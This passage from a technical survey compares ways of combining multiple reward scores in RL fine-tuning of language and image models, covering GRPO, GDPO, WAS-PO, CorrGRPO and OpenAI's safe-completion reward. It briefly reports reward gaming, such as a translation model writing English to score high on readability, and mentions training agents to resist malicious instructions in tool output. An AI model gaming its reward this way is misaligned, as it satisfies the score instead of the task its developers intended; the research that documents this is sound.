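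On a graph with one score on each axis, the compromise lies below the straight line between the two extremes. A weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the possible combinations, so it misses any that lie in a dent. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the Chebyshev rule as a way around this. The rule sets a target for each dimension, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and minimises the largest result. With targets of 1 and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1 for both extremes and 0.6 for the compromise, so the rule chooses the compromise, as the minimum does. Different weights make it favour different trade-offs.

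Even if a rule can select a trade-off, training may not find it. In the small simulated tasks of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Chebyshev rule found many more solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front than a weighted sum did, but still missed some. Both rules also lost solutions they had found earlier in training. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the reward vectors separate instead of combining them, found most of the solutions. But those tasks have only a few states and actions, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of responses.

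A generator that gives the expert answer half the time and the simplified answer the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise's (0.4, 0.4) on both dimensions. A chart of average scores would therefore show this generator as the better one, even though every answer it gives fails completely on either accuracy or clarity.

Whether a rule favours the alternating generator depends on whether the scores are combined before or after averaging across responses. *gTLO* (2022) explains this distinction for reinforcement learning in general. The minimum of the generator's average scores is 0.5, but the average of each response's minimum is 0. With a weighted sum, both orders give the same result. Fine-tuning normally combines each response's scores before averaging, so using the minimum favours the compromise. That makes sense for a patient who reads one answer, but variety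 might be better for a designer who asks for several drafts and keeps one.

### Helpfulness times safety in GPT-5

OpenAI multiplied scores together to form the reward when it trained GPT-5 on requests that could be dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. This made the models sensitive to wording. For example, the older model o3 gave full technical details when a user asked in neutral terms how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the request sounded slightly more suspicious.

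The newer method, called safe-completion training, scores the response instead of the user's apparent intent:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. A response gets a high helpfulness score if it does what the user asked well (direct helpfulness) or if it explains a refusal well and offers safe alternatives (indirect helpfulness). The table uses invented scores to show the effect.

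| Response to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Some borderline details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With the product, the full instructions get no reward, however useful they are. With the sum, they get almost as much reward as the bare refusal, and a weight of 1.2 on helpfulness would put them ahead. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward under the product, so the generator does best by being as helpful as the policy allows. In its answer to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

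Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four responses to each prompt from each model. A reasoning model graded every response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones.

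Part of that last gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives up to 3. A separate test is more convincing. Human reviewers compared the two versions' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, versus 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

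The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. GPT-5's responses were safe 9 percentage points more often on ambiguous requests and 10 points more often on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the difference.

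Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the safe-completion version also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning began. The results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying the scores works better than, say, taking the minimum of the two.

### Gates and vetoes for an image generator

For images, Ban and colleagues combined three scores to train FLUX.2-dev. The preference score comes from the scorer trained on Arena votes. For the faithfulness score, a judge model answers an average of 18 questions per prompt about the requested content, and the score is the share it answers with "yes". Some questions depend on others. If a prompt asks for tiny skulls and the image has none, the program also marks the question about their size as failed.

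The constraint score checks for things that shouldn't be in the image, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. It is needed because rewarding faithfulness alone encourages clutter. For example, when a prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid toy horse on the table.

The constraint score counts only for prompts that a model labelled as strict, because extra details are a fault only if the prompt rules them out. Without this gate, the generator sometimes removed harmless background details and left a blank white area.

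**The veto.** The researchers examined 205 failures of the generator trained on these three scores and built a detector for each of the two recurring faults, garbled text and a drift towards photographic images. A judge can spot garbled text in a single image. Excessive realism is easier to see by comparison, so the realism detector compares the new image with one from the original generator, and it applies only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

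When a detector finds a fault, the program removes any positive preference score:

adjusted preference = preference − v × max(preference, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector has found a fault and 0 otherwise, and the preference score is measured relative to the average image. An image with a preference score of +1.2 and garbled text gets a reward of 0. An image with a score of −0.5 stays at −0.5 whether or not it has garbled text. The veto is one-sided because an image without the fault gets no bonus. If the detectors' results were added as another score, the generator could raise its reward by passing the detectors' checks while neglecting everything else.

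The table shows how often the judge model Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator to the original. Every version with several scores weighted them equally.

| Scores used in training | 1,000 Arena prompts | 791 prompts from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.336 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.527 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.556 |
| All three, constraint on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.499 |
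| All three, constraint on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.563 |
| As above, with the detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.563 |
| As above, with the detectors as an added score | 0.526 | 0.467 |

The preference and faithfulness scores each helped little alone, but combining them clearly improved results. Adding the constraint score helped further on the Arena prompts, which are more demanding, but hardly at all on the other benchmark.

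The gate raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642. Each figure comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about 0.025, so this result alone is weak evidence. The gate also helped on the other benchmark and when PickScore replaced the Arena scorer, which makes the result more credible. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, however, the gain with the Arena scorer almost disappeared (0.556 to 0.562).

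The evidence that a veto works better than an added score is stronger. The veto reached 0.635 and the added score 0.526. With PickScore the figures were 0.571 and 0.419, so adding the detectors' results as a score made the generator worse than it was before training. The veto didn't improve on the version without detectors, which reached 0.642, but it did change the generator's strengths. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins, up from 3%, while the generator trained with the veto lost clearly to the original on 234 prompts, up from 204. Averaging the parameters of the two trained models gave the best result, 0.660.

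Human votes confirm the overall improvement. On Arena's public leaderboard, which uses blind votes, the averaged model raised FLUX.2-dev's Elo score from about 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. The version trained on the three scores without detectors had already reached 1,190. The researchers didn't report human votes for the version with the veto alone. A second generator, Ideogram 4, gained about 20 points when trained on the three scores plus one for text rendering, but that gain is close to the margin of error.

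### Scoring a rubric's criteria one by one or all at once

A prompt-specific rubric can have dozens of criteria, and the judge can either check each one separately or grade the whole response with the rubric as a guide. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two. In the separate version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies:

reward = sum of the weights of satisfied criteria / sum of all weights

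They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common mistakes to avoid 0.9. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, a response that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. Dividing by the total weight puts rubrics of different lengths on the same scale. In the version with a single overall rating, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and rates the response from 1 to 10.

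The overall rating gave the best results across the medical and science tests. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one overall score also recovered much of the lost appropriateness. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to control but sometimes brittle. A judge that reads the whole rubric can recognise that a missing emergency referral outweighs ten minor successes, even if nobody chose a weight that reflects this.

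Without separate verdicts for each criterion, a developer cannot see which criterion a response failed or apply new weights to old verdicts. Developers who keep separate verdicts can instead improve how they combine them, and two methods from 2026 do this in different ways.

### GEAR for criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria should count only if another criterion is met. A response shouldn't get credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the response gives medical advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a weighted sum counts such credits and penalties anyway, even when the judge is right about every criterion.

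Their method, GEAR, has a model mark these dependencies once for each rubric, before training. Each dependency has a retention factor, the share of a criterion's score that survives if the criterion it depends on fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is:

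adjusted score = original score × (p + (1 − p) × retention factor)

Here p is the adjusted score of the prerequisite. Suppose a judge gives a response 0.9 for its use of evidence but 0.3 for the accuracy of that evidence. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the score for using evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. If it is a weak one, the score falls to about 0.65. A criterion with several prerequisites is multiplied by one such factor for each. The program then adds the adjusted scores with the usual weights.

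Lv and colleagues trained two language models with GRPO and compared GEAR with a plain weighted sum and with hard gating, which removes a criterion's score completely when its prerequisite fails. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three training runs each.

| Combination rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
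| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. In human-labelled cases where the prerequisite held, hard gating kept 23% of the credit the response deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. The gate for strict prompts in Ban and colleagues' study avoids much of this problem because it depends only on the prompt. A mistaken label therefore affects every image for that prompt equally, instead of penalising one good image at random.

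A simpler fix than building a dependency graph is to write the condition into the criterion, for example "uses evidence well, and the evidence is accurate". This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3.

GEAR also relies on the dependencies being right. Two people who checked 180 of them found 92% valid, but they didn't look for ones the model had missed. When the researchers rewired the dependencies at random, the score on HealthBench was slightly lower than with a plain sum. The method also only handles cases where one criterion requires another to be met, so it can't represent alternatives, such as a rubric that accepts either of two treatments.

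### Rubric Response Theory

Instead of adding up points, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a rubric like an exam. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows from the statistics of educational testing. It assumes that each response has one underlying quality, z, and that better responses are more likely to satisfy every criterion. A criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones:

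probability of satisfying the criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of satisfying the criterion.

Suppose two criteria both have difficulty 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. A response of quality 1 satisfies the first criterion 98% of the time and the second 69% of the time. A response of quality −1 satisfies them 2% and 31% of the time. Whether a response satisfies the first criterion is therefore much better evidence of its quality.

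RRT starts by assuming that most responses are near average, then estimates the quality that best explains all of a response's verdicts and uses it as the reward. On a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a response that satisfies only the sharper criterion gets about +0.36, and one that satisfies only the blunter criterion gets about −0.36. If both criteria were worth the same number of points, the two responses would tie. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and continues training on new verdicts as the generator improves.

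The gains in training were modest and depended on the model. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria with RRT than with a weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, so the two small differences mean little. RRT also led to shorter responses for every model on every dataset.

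The stronger case for RRT is that it saves time. A criterion that nearly every response satisfies gives the judge little information, so the program can skip it and choose the most informative one for the current group. When the judge used half of the criteria, the average score for Qwen3.5-4B stayed within 0.1 points of the score from a weighted sum of all of them. Judging took about half as long, which shortened each training step by 24% to 29% on the medical and science data.

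RRT measures how well a criterion indicates quality, not how much it matters. If dangerous drug doses appear about as often in otherwise excellent responses as in poor ones, the criterion that checks for them will have low discrimination, and failing it will barely lower the reward. The assumption of a single quality also fails when criteria conflict, as correctness and clarity do in the blue-sky example. RRT suits rubrics whose criteria all measure roughly the same thing, but a requirement that a response must never fail still needs a veto or a product.

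## Normalising the scores before updating a language model

GRPO adds up each response's scores, then normalises the total by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A training program can instead normalise the scores on each dimension separately and then add the results. The order of these steps can determine whether training encourages or discourages a response.

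### The GRPO update

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO's extra network is typically about as large as the generator, and it has to predict the reward at every token, which is hard to learn when only the finished response receives a score. GRPO compares the responses with each other instead. If a prompt has G responses with total rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of response i is:

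Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

Every token in response i gets this same advantage. The program then adjusts the generator to increase the following quantity, which it averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses:

min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here q is the token's probability under the current generator divided by its probability when the generator wrote the response, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. KL is an estimate of how far the generator has moved from the reference model at that token, and β sets the size of the penalty.

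Clipping stops one batch from changing the generator too much. Suppose response B has an advantage of 1.10. As one of its tokens becomes more likely, the first part of the formula rises until q reaches 1.2, then stays at 1.32. If response C has an advantage of −1.61, making one of its tokens less likely stops raising this part of the formula once q falls to 0.8. The limit doesn't apply to changes in the wrong direction. If a token of C has become 1.3 times as likely, the minimum is the unclipped value, so the update still pushes the token's probability down.

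Clipping matters only if the program updates the model several times on the same batch. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so q was always 1. They sampled 64 responses to each question and set β to 0.04. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues, they subtracted the KL penalty from the training objective instead of the reward, which keeps the penalty out of the advantage. Training raised their model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

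### What adding first hides

Developers with several rewards usually add them and put the total into the GRPO formula. *GDPO* shows, using two yes/no rewards and two responses, that this can hide how much better one response is than another. Suppose the first response satisfies neither requirement. The totals are (0, 1) if the second response satisfies one requirement and (0, 2) if it satisfies both, but the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71) in both cases. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. The population version gives (−1, 1) both times.

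Dividing by the standard deviation causes this, because doubling the gap between two totals also doubles their standard deviation. Some versions of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, skip the division, which gives advantages of (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). But adding the scores before normalising also loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that two responses with equal totals then have equal advantages, whatever mix of scores produced them.

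Adding the scores before normalising them also favours whichever score varies most. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards vary independently and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward.

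Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese is to read. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each score separately before adding them, this rose to 68.8%.

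### GDPO's remedy

*GDPO*, which NVIDIA published four months later, uses the same idea and adds a final step:

1. For each dimension, subtract the group's average score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalised score by its weight and add the results.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch of prompts.

In the example with two yes/no rewards, the sums are (−0.71, 0.71) when the second response satisfies one requirement and (−1.41, 1.41) when it satisfies both. Each group's sums already average zero, so the third step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which preserves their signs and order. This step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some of NVIDIA's training runs failed to converge without it.

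The table shows the results of both methods for the four responses to the blue-sky prompt, with equal weights and population standard deviations. The middle columns show the normalised scores that GDPO adds together.

| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Length | GDPO, before the batch step | GRPO, adding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.4, 1) | +0.90 | −1.70 | +0.58 | −0.22 | +0.42 |
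| B (0.6, 0.9, 1) | −0.30 | +0.73 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.10 |
| C (0.9, 0.8, 0) | +0.90 | +0.24 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.61 |
| D (0.3, 0.9, 1) | −1.51 | +0.73 | +0.58 | −0.20 | +0.08 |

GRPO encourages A, but GDPO discourages it. Before normalisation, A is 0.225 above average on correctness, 0.35 below on clarity and 0.25 above on length, for a total of +0.125. GDPO divides each difference by that score's standard deviation, which is 0.25 for correctness, 0.21 for clarity and 0.43 for length. This enlarges A's disadvantage on clarity more than its advantages on the other two, so the total becomes negative. Length loses the most influence because it is a yes/no score, and one failure in a group of four gives it a large spread.

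GDPO improves on GRPO here by discouraging D, the mostly wrong response that B dominates. But it also ranks D slightly above A, which is accurate and merely hard to read. With equal weights, GDPO treats one standard deviation of clarity as worth one standard deviation of correctness. In this group, that makes a gain of 0.1 in clarity worth more than a gain of 0.1 in correctness, although nobody chose that trade-off.

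*GDPO* also counts how many distinct advantages each method can produce and finds far more with separate normalisation. More distinct values are useful only if they reflect differences that matter, and one of the paper's examples is wrong. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, although the paper says its advantages would be non-zero. The second reward is the exact opposite of the first, so the normalised scores cancel.

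### Tool calling, mathematics and code

NVIDIA's first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using four responses per prompt. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3, and the format score was 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
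| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both models, but the difference was smaller than the improvement either method made over the untrained models. Skipping GRPO's division made format scores much worse, probably because correctness spans six points and format only one. Without the division to enlarge them, differences in format produced only small updates.

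The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The next table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
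| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

All three models were more accurate on AIME before training, when they could write at length. Training with GDPO reduced their accuracy less than training with GRPO did, and kept more responses within the length limit. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of 3 percentage points is about one problem, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs for mathematics.

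Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, level in one and less accurate in four, including the AMC competition with Qwen3-4B, where GRPO led by 0.9 points. The length results were more consistent, with GDPO exceeding the limit less often in all fifteen comparisons. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness score fell and its longest responses grew after about 400 training steps, while GDPO continued to improve.

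Models trained with GDPO on two rewards passed 1 to 3 percentage points more test cases on each of four coding benchmarks. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but models trained with GDPO still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

Other researchers have found smaller differences in accuracy. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a coding model with seven rewards. Average pass rates for GRPO and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO's was 1.6 points higher for the largest. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026) compared the two methods on tool calling. On held-out prompts, GDPO was more accurate with three rewards, but GRPO was as accurate or slightly more accurate with two and four.

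The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) are less favourable. None of four versions of GDPO beat a baseline that counts the other rewards only when the answer is correct. One version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these failures are weak evidence against the method. Still, the proposed explanation is plausible. If a developer puts five rewards on the same scale and weights them equally, correctness counts for only a fifth of the total.

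### When rare failures and small differences count for more

GDPO gives a score more influence in groups where it varies less, unless it doesn't vary at all. If a share p of the responses passes a yes/no check, the score's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so passes and failures are 1/√(p(1 − p)) apart after normalisation. This distance is 2 when half the responses pass and about 4.1 when 15 out of 16 do, so a failure counts roughly twice as much in the second case. This may be why GDPO controlled length so well in the mathematics experiment, where few responses broke the limit after the early part of training.

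The same formula penalises a failure less when more responses in the group share it. Normalisation also doesn't stop high scores on other rewards from making up for the failure. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, notes that under GDPO a response with a safety violation can still have a positive total advantage. It uses ten responses per group and five rewards. If safety is a yes/no score and one response out of ten violates it, that response gets −3 for safety, and its other four normalised scores must average more than 0.75 to make up for it. If nine responses violate it, each gets about −0.33, and an average of just over 0.08 is enough.

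With graded scores, GDPO can also magnify differences that hardly matter. In Olaleye and colleagues' experiments, responses that passed the accuracy check had length scores between 0.61 and about 0.76. If all four responses in a group pass, GDPO stretches the small differences between their length scores to the same scale as a difference between right and wrong answers. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that GDPO may have wasted part of its training signal this way.

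A single unusual response can also dominate. If 15 responses tie and the sixteenth differs, the sixteenth receives half of the group's total absolute advantage. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this concentration by replacing the normalisation formula. Its method, RDPO, sorts a group's scores on one dimension and takes logarithms of the gaps between neighbours, which shrinks large gaps more than small ones. It then spaces the responses along a bell curve in proportion to the resulting gaps. An exceptional response still ranks first, but the method limits its lead over the others.

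### How correlated rewards count repeatedly

Normalising each reward separately gives them all the same spread, but it doesn't account for overlap between them. If a judge always gives readability the same score as clarity, clarity counts twice, as in the earlier example with response D. A partial overlap has a similar but weaker effect.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5, and their normalised scores have a correlation of 0.8. Olaleye and colleagues measure how strongly the combined advantage moves with each reward by taking that reward's weight and adding every other weight multiplied by the correlation between the two rewards. This gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 for correctness and 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3 for format. The developer meant format to count half as much as correctness, but the advantage follows format almost as closely as it follows correctness.

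Such correlations are common, partly because developers create them. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the program set the format, length and structure scores to zero whenever a response scored zero for accuracy, so all the scores tended to rise and fall together. The researchers estimate from correlations measured across training batches that this overlap accounted for 34% of the variance of a plain weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

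### WAS-PO's correction and how it can reverse a reward

Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, removes the overlap before applying the weights. The technique, called whitening, converts the normalised scores into uncorrelated ones that stay as close as possible to the originals:

combined advantage = wᵀ Σ^(−1/2) a

In this formula, a is the list of a response's normalised scores, w is the list of weights, and Σ is the table of correlations between rewards. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of that table, removes the correlations. The program estimates Σ with a running average over training and normalises the result over the batch. RDPO had already used whitening in May 2026, after its own normalisation step, to train Meituan's language model LongCat-Flash. Bai and colleagues report that the full method improved instruction following and writing, and gave broadly competitive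 results in reasoning and coding.

Whitening is equivalent to changing the weights on the normalised scores. The table shows the resulting weights when the developer chooses 1 for correctness and 0.5 for format.

| Correlation between the rewards | Resulting weight on correctness | Resulting weight on format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | −0.25 |

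At a correlation of 0.9, training punishes good formatting. More generally, if the two weights are a and b, with a larger than b, the reward with weight b becomes negative when:

correlation > 2ab / (a² + b²)

The threshold is 0.8 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. With equal weights it is 1, so neither reward's effect can reverse. RDPO adds its whitened scores with equal weights, which largely protects the tasks where it uses only two rewards.

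The reversal happened when Olaleye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics. A correct answer earned 1, and only a correct answer could earn another 0.3 for being in the requested form. At step 10, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.55. The format score then fell from 0.67 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500. Accuracy still rose, from 0.68 to 0.81, because the program accepted the last number in a response when it found no marked answer. With GDPO, both scores reached 0.86.

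As the model stopped formatting its answers, the correlation between the rewards also fell, to roughly 0.41 by step 50. That value would have been low enough to end the reversal, but the running average of the correlation changed too slowly. It started from 0.98 and could hardly have dropped below the threshold before step 58, by which time most of the damage had happened.

The results for tool calling were mixed. The training reward in the next table is the average weighted reward over all 500 steps, so it isn't comparable between rows. Held-out accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

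| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three and four rewards, WAS-PO earned about 4% more reward than GDPO during training and led in all ten pairs of runs. On new prompts, however, it scored slightly lower than GDPO with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four. The four-reward result on new prompts comes from only two runs per method.

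WAS-PO also normalises each reward over the whole batch, whereas GDPO does so within each prompt's group. Responses to easy prompts then tend to get positive advantages even if they are no better than other responses to the same prompt. With two rewards, a version with this change but without whitening also did worse than GDPO. The researchers didn't run that version with three or four rewards, so whitening may not be responsible for the higher training reward. They don't recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy.

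### What a weight is meant to weight

Whether overlap needs correcting depends on what the developer means by a weight. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish several meanings, three of which correspond to the methods above.

A weight can set the value of a raw point. If correctness has a weight of 2, each extra point of correctness is worth two points of a dimension with a weight of 1. On this reading, a response that improves on two correlated dimensions should earn credit for both, and the correlation needs no correction. GRPO fits this reading because it adds the scores before normalising. Under GDPO, a weight sets the value of one standard deviation within the group, so the value of a raw point changes from prompt to prompt. Under WAS-PO, the weight applies to each score after its overlap with the others has been removed.

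A developer can't tell from the correlation alone which of these is right. Scores for clarity and readability may correlate because the judge can't distinguish between them, in which case the reward counts one quality twice. Accuracy and safety in medical answers may correlate because careful answers tend to have both, and a developer may well want to reward both. In the first case, merging the two scores is simpler than whitening and can't reverse either of them. Olaleye and colleagues suggest merging near-duplicates for this reason. They also advise against whitening a safety reward unless the program prevents its resulting weight from becoming negative.

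### CorrGRPO

Hu and colleagues keep the raw total and use correlations only to set the size of the update. Their method, CorrGRPO, replaces the standard deviation in GRPO's formula:

advantage = (total − group average) / √(sum of all correlations between rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself and counts every pair twice. For two unrelated rewards, the sum is 2, so the program divides by its square root, about 1.41. For two identical rewards, the sum is 4, so the program divides by 2. The researchers aim to make updates smaller when rewards overlap, without letting a reward on a large scale dominate that adjustment.

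In the blue-sky example, the three dimensions mostly conflict, and their correlations add up to only 0.36. CorrGRPO gives advantages of about +0.21 for A, +0.54 for B, −0.79 for C and +0.04 for D, which are roughly half of GRPO's and have the same signs. The direction of the update for a single prompt is always the same under both methods, so CorrGRPO still slightly encourages D. CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt contributes to the batch.

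CorrGRPO therefore doesn't correct the overlap that WAS-PO addresses. Hu and colleagues note that duplicating a reward doesn't double the advantage under their method. The same is true of GRPO, because doubling every total also doubles the standard deviation. If there is a third reward, both methods still count the duplicated one twice relative to it.

CorrGRPO also gives (−0.5, 0.5) for totals of both (0, 1) and (0, 2), the case that motivated GDPO. When one response satisfies two requirements that the other fails, GDPO counts this as twice the achievement, while CorrGRPO counts the second success as a repeat of the first. Either interpretation could be right, because two requirements can be perfectly correlated in a group of two whether they measure the same thing or different things.

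In the coding experiments, CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate for every model size. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 51.5% after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% with GDPO, 47.3% with GRPO and 47.6% before training. With CorrGRPO, it solved 24.1% of the LeetCode problems most similar to its training data, compared with 15.8% with GRPO, a difference of about 19 of the 228 problems. The smaller models gained only 1 to 2 percentage points over GRPO on these problems, which could easily be chance.

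Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. On AgentDojo, the benchmark they trained on, switching from GRPO to CorrGRPO raised the smallest model's combined score for usefulness and security from 60.1% to 89.6%, but lowered the largest model's from 80.3% to 79.6%. When the correlation-based division was added to GDPO, its average pass rate on code fell from 48.9% to 48.2%.

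### Unequal gains among rubric criteria

Rubrics have a version of the same scaling problem. Fan and colleagues found that equally weighted criteria can have unequal gains, where a criterion's gain is how much satisfying it raises the judge's score. A response that satisfies one criterion with a gain of 20 can therefore beat one that satisfies three criteria with gains of 5 each.

Fan and colleagues divided the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts. The first depends on how many more criteria one response satisfies, the second on whether those criteria have unusually large or small gains, and the third on random variation in the judge's scores. With Mistral-7B as the judge, ranking by raw score was correct for 99.0% of pairs when the second part favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

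Dividing each criterion's score by its gain removes the second part but can make the third worse, because it magnifies the judge's errors on criteria with small gains. GDPO divides by the spread of the scores rather than the gain, which carries a similar risk. When responses barely differ on a criterion, most of the spread may be the judge's noise, and normalisation scales it up to match the spread on other criteria.

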